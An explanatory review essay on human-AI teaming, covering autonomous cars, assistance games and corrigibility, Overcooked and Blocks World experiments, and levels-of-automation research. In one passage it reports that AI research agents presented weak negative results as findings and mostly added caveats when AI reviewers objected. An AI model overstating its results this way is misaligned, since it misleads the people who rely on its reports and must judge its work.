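The cars still depend on people outside them. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about a situation, it can request help from remote staff, who answer its questions or suggest a route but do not drive the car remotely. This support is economical only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation first, and that the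 surge of requests had created a backlog.

A surge in requests for help is hard to absorb. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 cars needs help once in every 50 hours of driving, and each request takes a minute to answer. That is 20 minutes of work an hour, which one person can handle easily. If a power cut makes every car need help four times an hour, the fleet needs about 67 people at once. The company can keep that many people on standby, accept the delays, or make the cars able to handle a power cut without help.

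Pedestrians and emergency crews have no such link to the car. Someone stepping off a kerb often looks to see whether the driver has noticed her. Waymo's cars have a roof display that can show they are giving way, which restores some of the observability lost without a driver. Firefighters may need a car to reverse out of a street they have just closed, and they would normally shout or wave to its driver. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in 2023 in which driverless cars got in its way. Waymo now trains emergency crews to deal with its cars, so some of the coordination is now done by people who never chose to use the cars.

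### Where the interdependence goes

Critics of substitution object to a practice that dates to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed which functions people perform better and which machines do, so that engineers could divide a job between them. Such comparisons became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at" (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued that this method cannot work, because automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

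Bradshaw and Johnson, two of the main proponents of the limit claim, took this further with Robert Hoffman and David Woods in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013). They wrote that even when a household robot does many things on its own, a person still has to set its goals, monitor it and control its progress. They also argued that no machine is autonomous in every setting. A thermostat works very well on its own in a house, for example, but would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A machine can perform very well in the conditions its designers expected and fail badly when they change, so someone has to handle the exceptions. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) made a similar case to military buyers in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, warning that automation gives operators extra monitoring to do.

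The 2026 examples mostly support these predictions about roles. Sumner set goals and monitored the process, and Waymo's remote staff deal with exceptions. The copies of the model disrupted each other's files, which suggests that interdependence can also shift to the machines, since replacing one programmer with 64 machines creates a team that needs coordinating.

The critics are right that a person's role seldom disappears, but moving interdependence elsewhere can still reduce the total amount of coordination. Sumner estimated that his 11 days of supervision replaced about three years of engineers' work. A remote worker who answers occasional queries from many cars has much less coordinating to do than all the drivers those cars would otherwise need. Bradshaw and colleagues conceded that designers could reasonably aim to minimise human involvement in some manufacturing jobs, and they described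 NASA software built to run distant spacecraft because signals from Earth would arrive too late. *To automate or not to automate* (2023) also allows that designers can automate some tasks without overtly affecting the operator.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that people use up whatever time automation saves. They cite the "law of stretched systems", the principle that people exploit every improvement to do more or to work faster. This may be why automation so often fails to make anyone less busy. The objection is weaker when people want automation for its output. For example, a mathematician may be exhausted by the number of new theorems that automation produces, but would still have the theorems.

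### Work that nobody can check automatically

In 2013 Bradshaw and colleagues could point out that virtually all of the most challenging uses of autonomous machines still involved people in crucial roles. Whether a task needs people now seems to depend more on how easily its result can be checked than on how difficult it is, since the Riemann hypothesis was as difficult as problems get. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones.

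Their main evidence is an experiment on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished submissions to a leading conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

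The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither made much progress on its question. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers but discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They then presented these weak negative results as findings.

The agents checked their work by sending drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human reviewers found later and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In the Bun port, by contrast, a failing test came with an error that the model could trace to a particular piece of code. A comment that an experiment is badly conceived gives much less indication of what to do next. So if a machine is to work alone for long, its checks have to help it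 improve as well as detect failure.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures, but the result may not hold for stronger models released since. No researcher worked alongside the agent in any condition, so the experiment can show that autonomy was not enough but not whether better mutual understanding would have helped.

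The dispute is therefore about how much valuable work machines can do apart from people, with the results checked afterwards. People can increase that share by writing tests before handing over a program, stating a problem formally, or dividing a project so that nobody has to wait for the machine's next choice. Machines can do some of this preparation too. But someone must know what they want precisely enough to state it in advance, and in much work people discover what they want only as they see early results. Checking can also take a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took an expert days.

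No one has measured how much work meets both conditions. If most work does, or can be made to, the limit claim may be correct but matter less and less. But if much of the most valuable work consists of deciding what is worth doing while other people's plans keep changing, more capable machines will still need partners who can follow and redirect them.

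## The views that machines should model people, or should remain tools

When a person and a machine work together, designers can rely mostly on the machine to understand the person or mostly on the person to understand the machine. Some researchers want machines to learn what their users know, want and are likely to do next. Others want machines to remain predictable and easy to control so that people can understand them, and they think that calling a machine a teammate misleads people about what it can do.

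### Thought partners

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, argued for machines that understand their users. They call such a machine a thought partner. It should take account of its user's goals, plans, false beliefs, and limited time and attention. It should also behave and communicate in ways the user can easily follow, and the two should share an accurate picture of the task. Like Klein's group, they want people and machines to understand each other, but they are much more hopeful that machines can understand people.

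One of their examples is WatChat. When a programmer asks why a program produced a surprising output, WatChat looks for a misconception that would have led her to expect something else, then gives an explanation that corrects it. Another system, CLIPS, interprets instructions based on what both parties are doing. If someone asks it to prepare the vegetables while she kneads the dough, it can infer that they are making pizza, which helps it work out what she needs.

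Collins and colleagues argued that engineers should deliberately build models of the user's beliefs and goals into such systems. They thought language models imitated human behaviour well but did not reliably reason about other minds, so any understanding of the user that emerged from training alone might be brittle.

### Inferring an unstated goal

The assistance game, a mathematical model of a machine that helps someone without knowing her goal, makes the idea more exact. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a preference that only the person knows. The robot does best by finding out what she wants and helping her get it. It should not come to want the same things itself. For example, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they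 want coffee, without coming to want coffee.

Their smallest example is about making office supplies:

1. A person values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The robot starts by treating every value of *θ* as equally likely.
2. The person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each.
3. The robot sees her choice and revises its beliefs about *θ*.
4. The robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, whichever is worth most if *θ* equals its average estimate.

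Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, which are worth 1.02 to her, while one of each would be worth 1. A robot that assumes she is simply making what she likes best learns only that *θ* is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50.

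She does better by making one of each. She gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally, so the total rises from about 46.9 to 51. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever *θ* is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth 92(1 − *θ*) = 51, the same as 51 of each, which are worth 51 whatever *θ* is.

The person ends up teaching and the robot learning, although neither role is part of the rules. This works only if she can predict how the robot will interpret her choice, and if the robot expects her to choose with that in mind.

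Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) used a block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* to show that a robot can even become impossible to correct if it interprets actions too literally. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot assigns only a 20% probability to that.

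She puts her block at the side. If the robot assumes that she is building as she would alone, it expects someone who wanted the tall shape to do this half the time. It raises the chance of the wide shape only to one in three, puts its own block on top, and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants the tall shape and completes it. So she cannot get the wide shape if the robot initially gives it less than a one-in-three chance.

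A robot that treats a person's move as a signal assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. This lets the person correct the robot whatever it believed at first. However, someone who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side will get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that people still gain influence over the outcome, even if they do not mean to signal. Their result is a calculation that they did not test with people.

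Earlier assistance games were about as small as these. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Their assistant watches a person build a house but cannot see the plan. It predicts which kind of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves. It learned by working with a simulated builder based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. An assistant trained by a standard trial-and-error method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points.

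They then asked people to build the same house alone and with several helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the new assistant 3.1 on average, an expert human helper 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate human helpers 1.7. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break others like them.

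An assistant that can use language can also ask the user questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asks only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden on the user. In tests on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less as they reasoned more. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answers without checking whether they had understood the question. The users in all these tests were simulated, so they may have been easier to understand than real people.

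### Cooking with strangers

More evidence from live partners comes from *Overcooked*, a cooperative video game in which players share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, had already produced agents that could beat experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues wanted to know whether it also produces good partners for people.

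They expected cooperation to be harder than competition because an opponent's mistakes raise an agent's score, while a partner's mistakes lower it. In their illustration, an agent in a competitive game expects to score 3 and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In a cooperative game, an agent expects 8 and gets 1 when its partner errs. An agent that has played only with copies of itself is badly prepared for a partner's mistakes.

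Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, some with a population of other agents, and some with a simple model of human play based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The people learned to anticipate these habits and adapted to the agents, which could not adapt to them. This is probably why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with simulated partners.

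A popular alternative, which needs no records of human play, is to train an agent with many simulated partners that differ in habits and skill. Researchers hope this will prepare the agent for people, but it can still miss what someone wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a player was trying to make tomato soup, but the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

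More recent agents have done better with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes an agent trained with a variety of imperfect partners. In a test with 40 people, participants collided with it less often than with rival agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in training. They also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. In a test with 73 people, it scored higher than five rivals in two kitchens it had never seen, although four of the rivals had trained in those kitchens. The participants also rated it the most adaptable.

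Zhang and colleagues did not train this agent on human play. Carroll's group had already suggested that practice in enough different kitchens might teach an agent general habits of coordination. So an agent may need to be ready for many kinds of partner more than it needs an accurate model of people. But the two are not entirely separate, since the agent predicted its simulated partners' movements much better than chance, and Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill level from the agent's internal state.

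General-purpose language models can now also write programs that are good partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had them write programs to play a harder version of *Overcooked*. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with their training partners but only 36 with agents from a separate training run. Programs that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions averaged 200 with their own copies and 196 with each other. Researchers had expected such a result to require new training methods.

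This weakens Collins and colleagues' case for building explicit models of other minds, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' results suggest that explicit reasoning about the user still helps. Chirra and colleagues did not test their programs with live players, and they warn that success between programs made in the same way does not guarantee success with other partners. The studies with live players used the simpler version of the game, where goals are easy to infer because both players can see the whole kitchen and normally want the same thing.

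### The case for tools

In 2004 William Clancey argued that machines can assist people but not collaborate with them, because a machine has tasks but no projects of its own. He had studied a field expedition in the Canadian Arctic, where scientists each pursued their own research and coordinated for mutual benefit.

His objection applies to the Basic Compact because Klein and colleagues expect its parties to relax some of their own goals. A machine with no projects of its own has nothing to give up, so its cooperation cannot show the same commitment as a person's. People may also feel less obligation towards it. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe research by Arlette van Wissen and colleagues, who found that in negotiations people trusted computer agents as much as they trusted other people but treated the agents less fairly.

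Designers of assistance games can accept much of this. They want a robot without projects, because any purpose of its own could conflict with the person's. A machine can also carry out the duties of a compact without a motive. Tambe's simulated pilots, for example, told each other when a mission was over because their rules required it. Clancey's point matters more in situations the rules don't cover. A colleague with a stake in an expedition may notice that the plan has stopped making sense, while a machine can judge the plan only against goals that it was given or inferred.

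Charles Billings and David Woods doubted, on more practical grounds, that machines could infer people's intentions and states of mind reliably enough to be depended on. Woods wanted automation to be a team player, but he asked for machines that operators could observe and redirect, which do not have to infer what an operator is thinking. Billings's 1991 NASA guidelines for aircraft automation required automated systems to be predictable. They also called for people and automation to know each other's intentions, which leaves room for some modelling of the pilot.

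Recent work gives these doubts some support. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asked language models to list all of a person's goals when a robot knew only some of them. The strongest model found 75% of the hidden goals in one set of problems, but models could find many of the goals and still get most lists wrong by leaving out a goal or adding a wrong one. Timing is also difficult. *MindZero* (2026) points out that a helper that waits until it is certain may help too late, while one that guesses early can incur large penalties by working towards the wrong goal.

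Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a way to automate more without relying on such guesses. Engineers often rank systems on a single scale from full human control to full automation, which implies that more of one means less of the other. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman treated human control and automation as separate scales and urged designers to aim high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the exposure, focuses and steadies the picture, while the photographer frames the scene, sees a preview and decides when to shoot.

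He accepted that some devices belong elsewhere on the two scales. An airbag has to act before a person could decide to, and a pianist wants to play the notes herself. But he thought the teammate metaphor encouraged designers to imitate people when they could give them more powerful tools. He also wanted it to be clear that people remain responsible for what those tools do.

Collins and colleagues share some of these concerns. They acknowledge that the word "teammate" suggests that people and machines are equals, and that people may rely too much on a thought partner. They also warn that a model of someone's thinking can be used to manipulate her as well as help her.

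### What each design leaves to the person

A machine that adapts to its user may become harder for her to predict, even when it improves. Gal and Grosz note that an update may make a system more accurate overall but reduce the trust of people for whom its predictions no longer work. One remedy is to personalise the updates. In a test by Jonathan Martinez and colleagues, this made a system both more accurate and more compatible with its users' expectations.

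The inflexible agents in *Overcooked* show the advantage of a machine that does not change. They took the same route every time, so people could learn it and keep out of the way. A defender of tools could say that people master any instrument this way. But the people had to do all the adjusting, and these pairs still scored lower than pairs in which the agent could adjust too.

A machine that cannot interpret its user also leaves her to repair every misunderstanding. The camera spares her most of this work because its preview shows a mistake at once and she can easily take another picture. Someone who asks for a large program gets no such preview and may discover only weeks later that the machine misunderstood her. Even a simple tool sometimes has to guess what its user intends. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driver who may or may not stop at a pharmacy on the way home. If a navigation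 system detects heavy traffic near the pharmacy, it needs some idea of the driver's plans to determine whether a warning would be useful or merely distracting.

Designers can combine parts of both approaches. A machine could infer what its user wants, show her its guess, and let her correct it before acting. It could also help without settling on a guess. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong model of someone's goals could lead a machine to harm her, so it trains assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next. Such an assistant might open several doors without deciding which one she wants to go through. Chirra and colleagues studied programs that suggest another combination. These programs adjust to their partners during a game, but they are ordinary code that an engineer can inspect beforehand.

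### Evidence that would favour either view

The existing experiments mostly compare one way of modelling people with another. In the Minecraft study, the participants knew which house they were building and the assistant did not. Someone who preferred tools would have let the participants give the assistant the plan, or select a wall and tell it to finish the job, but no participant had either option. The study shows that good inference is better than poor inference or no help, but not whether it is better than good controls.

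A fairer test would give two groups equally capable machines. One group's machine would learn about its user and adapt, while the other's would behave consistently and offer previews, direct commands and an undo button. Researchers would measure the quality of the work, the time people spent checking and correcting it, and how well people could predict the machine's next action. The test would have to last weeks, because people need time to master a tool and an adaptive machine needs time to learn about its user. It should also include people who change their minds or behave unlike anyone in the training data.

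The case for modelling people would be much stronger if people working with the adaptive machine did better work, spent less time on repairs and could still predict what it would do. The case for tools would be stronger if the consistent machine did as well on ordinary work and caused fewer serious errors when people behaved unexpectedly. The answer may also depend on the task. Inferring a person's goal should be most useful when the goal is hard to put into words and mistakes are easy to undo, while direct control should be most useful when someone can state the goal exactly or a wrong guess would be dangerous.

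## Whether team performance falls as machine autonomy rises

Designers must choose how much a machine should do without direction. Johnson and colleagues used the game Blocks World for Teams to test whether less than full autonomy works best when people cannot easily follow the machine. Much more evidence comes from simulated cockpits, control rooms and cars, but most of it is about the related question of how well people cope when automation fails.

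### Blocks World for Teams

The game takes place on a map of nine rooms, which contain a random assortment of coloured blocks. A person and a software agent each move a figure around the map, and together they have to deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set order of colours. They cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in the room it is in. The person also gives the agent its orders. The four versions of the agent differed in how much a single order covered:

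1. At the lowest level, the person directed every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
2. At the second level, one order covered several steps, but the person still made all the decisions.
3. At the third level, she could tell the agent to find or deliver a colour. The agent decided where to look and always tried the nearest room it had not yet searched.
4. At the highest level, she told the agent once to achieve the goal. It did everything else, including choosing which colour to fetch.

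Johnson and colleagues wanted to rule out the usual explanations for trouble with automation. Their agent made no mistakes and kept a complete record of what it had seen. It searched the way most human players did, to make it easy to predict. At each level of autonomy, the person could use only the broadest orders available, so she could not micromanage a capable agent. But the agent reported only that it had finished a task, not what it had found or what it would do next.

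Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology practised until they were proficient and then played once at each level of autonomy. As autonomy rose, they found the agent less demanding to work with and gave it fewer orders, but they also became less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Johnson and colleagues obtained test results of 34.2 for the fall in burden and 49.7 for the rise in opacity, both well above the 7.8 needed for statistical significance.

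The effect on performance was much less clear. Average completion time was shortest at an intermediate level of autonomy, as predicted, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). If autonomy had no effect, differences at least this large would appear about one time in five.

Johnson and colleagues add that the highest level of autonomy was not the fastest for 83% of the participants, or 20 of the 24. This is weak evidence. With four levels, chance alone would make some other level the fastest for 75% of people, or 18 of the 24, and would produce a result of 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

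The errors are better evidence that coordination suffered. The agent blocked the person's way into a room significantly more often at the highest level than at any other. The two players also sometimes held blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort because the team needed only one of each. This happened almost only at the highest level, where the agent chose its own colours without telling the person. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment, by dropping them in the corridor or delivering them out of order. Five were lost at the highest level and three at the lowest, where the workload was greatest, but ten is too few to establish a pattern.

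The agent also spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the team did not finish significantly sooner.

When Johnson and colleagues asked which team had performed best, 63% of participants chose the third level and only 17% the fourth. Participants also significantly preferred to play with the third-level agent again. One described it as "automatic, but still have control", and others said they could anticipate it. Some praised it for being clever or undemanding, although the fourth-level agent could do more and needed fewer orders. Johnson and colleagues suspect that counting orders misses some kind of burden. Keeping track of a silent partner could be one such burden.

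### What the game can and cannot show

The experiment shows that a machine can become harder to follow without becoming less reliable. It also shows that workload and awareness can fall together, so a designer who measures only workload will miss the drop in awareness. It does not show that the team got slower.

The experiment was probably too small to detect a modest difference in completion times. Johnson and colleagues estimate that these times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a mistake such as fetching the same colour twice might waste 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation of a single run and each player's runs vary independently, an experiment in which everyone plays once at each level of autonomy would need about 450 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two levels. With 24 people, the difference would have to be about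 130 seconds to give the same chance.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues were less cautious in *RT4T*, a later paper about the same game. They wrote that performance had turned downwards as measured by time, error rates and user rankings. The rankings and some of the error data support this, but the time data do not.

At the highest level of autonomy, a one-word message from the agent naming the colour it was fetching might have prevented most of the duplicated work. Nobody played with an agent that sent such messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of keeping the person uninformed. Johnson and colleagues left the messages out on purpose, because their prediction concerns autonomy without support, and they argue that many real systems are just as opaque. The experiment tests that prediction fairly, but it provides little evidence about how much autonomy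 a more communicative agent could have.

The agent also had very little information about the person. *RT4T* points out that from the third level onwards, it chose rooms without the information she had when choosing for it. It might walk to a room she had just searched. Some of the loss in team performance with greater autonomy may therefore come from the agent's lack of information about its partner. To fix that, the person would need a way to tell the agent what she knew, which a better display of the agent's plans would not provide.

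The fourth-level agent could complete the task by itself, but the experiment did not test it alone or with a second agent in the person's place. If two agents that shared information beat every mixed team, an advocate of full autonomy could accept all these findings and still recommend removing the person.

### Moving the peak

*RT4T* describes a second experiment, in which 12 people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. As the required order of colours became more complicated, the players tried to coordinate more often. About 60% of what they said was help that the task did not strictly require, such as saying where they had seen a colour or how far they had got. They mostly described the rooms and divided up the work when the order was simple, and mostly gave each other progress updates when it was complicated.

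Johnson and colleagues take the frequency of these messages as a sign that optional help is important. They do not report whether teams that exchanged more help did better, so we cannot tell how much the help improved performance. The experiment does show that people readily volunteer the kind of information that the software agent did not share.

Coactive design is a method for finding such gaps before anyone builds the machine. Johnson and colleagues break a job into small tasks and list the knowledge, skills and resources each task needs. They then consider several ways of dividing the work, in which one party performs a task and the others support it. For every task, they rate the performer from fully capable to incapable. They also rate whether a supporter could provide something essential, make the work more reliable, make it more efficient, or add nothing. Wherever support is possible,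 they work out what each party needs to observe, predict and direct in the other.

In the block game, the agent can choose a colour by itself, so an engineer who considered only capability would add nothing to support that choice. But the person can make the choice more efficient because she knows what she is carrying. This suggests that the agent should announce its colour, that she should be able to send it after another one, and that both should know who gives way if they choose the same one. An agent with these features could still be as autonomous as the fourth-level one. If the method works, performance should peak at a higher level of autonomy, or keep rising.

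The aim is to provide enough support for the work, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. Each improvement in support also requires some coordination of its own. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to avoid obstacles, for example, has to tell the dog where to go. At some point, another improvement will not be worth the added coordination.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams from eight countries guided simulated robots through disaster-response tasks, and their team came first. This shows that the method is practical, but the teams also differed in skill, software and experience, so it is unclear how much the method contributed to the win.

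### Gains in routine work and losses in failures

Researchers usually study these questions using levels of automation, which rank how much of a task the machine does. At a low level, the machine might suggest several options. At a higher level, it carries out one of them unless the person objects, and at the top level it acts without consulting anyone. The related term "degree of automation" also takes account of which stages of the work the machine does. These stages are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

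In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their group's 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the group ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance tended to rise with the degree of automation while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but to fall with it when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Situation awareness, or people's grasp of what was going on, also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

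The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or interpreted information with machines that also chose what to do. The correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although six experiments are too few to estimate them precisely. One explanation is that people keep track of a situation partly by deciding how to respond to it.

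These results count against a simple version of the limit claim. While the machines worked, more automation generally went with better performance. Defenders of the claim can't easily reply that the people and machines were working in parallel, because the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, holds that experiments of this kind involve interdependent work. A correlation between rankings could still hide a modest peak in performance in some of the experiments. The machines also differed from the block-game agent, which never failed. That agent's silence made the players get in each other's way while everything was working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns people who are slow to recover after a failure.

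Whether the losses outweigh the gains depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose that more automation raises a team's score by 5 points in routine work and lowers it by 45 during failures. The team's average score rises as long as failures take up less than 10% of the time. But an average score is a poor guide where a single failure can kill people.

Making the machine more reliable helps less than one might expect, because failures become rarer but harder to recover from. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less likely to notice critical information and be able to take over as a system automates more and its automation becomes more reliable. Greater reliability can still reduce total harm. If failures become ten times rarer and each one does three times as much harm, total harm falls by 70%.

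Some experiments support an intermediate level of automation as a compromise. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets for a pilot. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept control of the weapon's release than when the computer did everything. But according to the National Academies, the gain in awareness at intermediate levels is generally too small to solve the problem.

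The effect of automation depends a lot on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, concludes that drivers who take up other tasks are less aware of the situation than people driving manually. This was true for both highly automated cars and adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends making automation more transparent so that people recover better from its failures. Coactive design proposes something similar for different reasons.

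### A test with nuclear operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent 20 years on realistic simulator studies of industrial control, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. They gave a 2018 talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students. In routine work, more automation helped in one of these four, hurt in another and made no significant difference in the other two.

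This is a good reason not to assume that results from students carry over to professionals, but it is weak evidence that they don't. The experiment in which automation hurt performance had six participants, and one that found no significant effect had three people in each condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator followed set procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised assistant at one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. More automation did not significantly affect the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the fault, and their situation awareness improved.

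Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed while the assistant kept working. A working assistant might well help people manage a fault, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop.

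The main objection is persuasive about the lumberjack effect. But operators of real plants must handle faulty equipment while their automation is working, so it is useful to know that a highly automated assistant did not make experienced crews noticeably worse at this. The crews may also have been unusually alert, because they met a similar fault in every scenario.

The assistant in this study was carrying out a written procedure that the crew could also follow, so they had a good idea of what it would do next. The students in the block game had no such guide to which colour the agent would choose. If shared procedures kept the crews aware of the plant, the result fits the view that autonomy does little harm when people can predict the machine. The experiment did not vary how predictable the assistant was, so this remains a guess.

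### The dispute over levels of automation

Some of the disagreement is about whether levels of automation are a useful scale. Bradshaw, Dekker, Woods and others extend their criticism of substitution to these levels, which they think impose a fixed division of work. Jamieson and Skraaning add that practitioners have tried the levels and given them up. Several airlines based policies on a simple hierarchy of levels, then dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other systems in ways that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

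The best-known defenders of levels are Endsley and David Kaber, an engineer who has run many of the experiments with her. The National Academies summarise their case in four points:

- Levels give a definite meaning to the word "semi-autonomous" by spelling out the ways in which people and machines can share control.
- They allow researchers to measure systematically how automation affects awareness, workload and performance.
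- They need not be fixed, because a system can change level as the work goes on.
- Anyone who automates a task has to decide how much of it to automate, whether or not they call the result a level.

Kaber accepts some of the criticism. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his 2018 paper, which opened a journal's special issue on the subject, discussed complaints that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. He also acknowledged that experiments on levels have produced inconsistent results and called for more detailed models. After 65 years of imprecise predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason to expect more detail to help. They are not enthusiastic about the alternatives either, and warn against explaining everything by teamwork or trust.

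The block game gives both sides some support. Johnson's group includes prominent critics of levels, but it had to rank the four agents by autonomy to test its own prediction. It relied partly on a scale from 1978, which could not clearly separate the first two agents, so it also considered how long a person could ignore each agent before the agent stopped being productive.

The ranking also doesn't show what changed from one agent to the next. The fourth agent, unlike the third, decided who fetched what, and this led to the duplicated work. An agent that chose the colours but left the choice of rooms to the person might rank no higher than the third and still duplicate work as the fourth did. The level of autonomy at which performance peaks may therefore depend on the order in which people hand decisions over, and a general rule about the best level is unlikely to hold across tasks.

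A machine's level of autonomy can change during the work, with either the system or the operator choosing the level. A 2021 review by Calhoun, which the National Academies cite, found that letting the operator choose generally led to better performance, lower workload and greater satisfaction, although it had few studies to draw on. Operators who choose the level can prepare for the change, but when they are very busy they may not have time to choose.

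### Teams compared with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Teams typically did worse than the better of the two alone on decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

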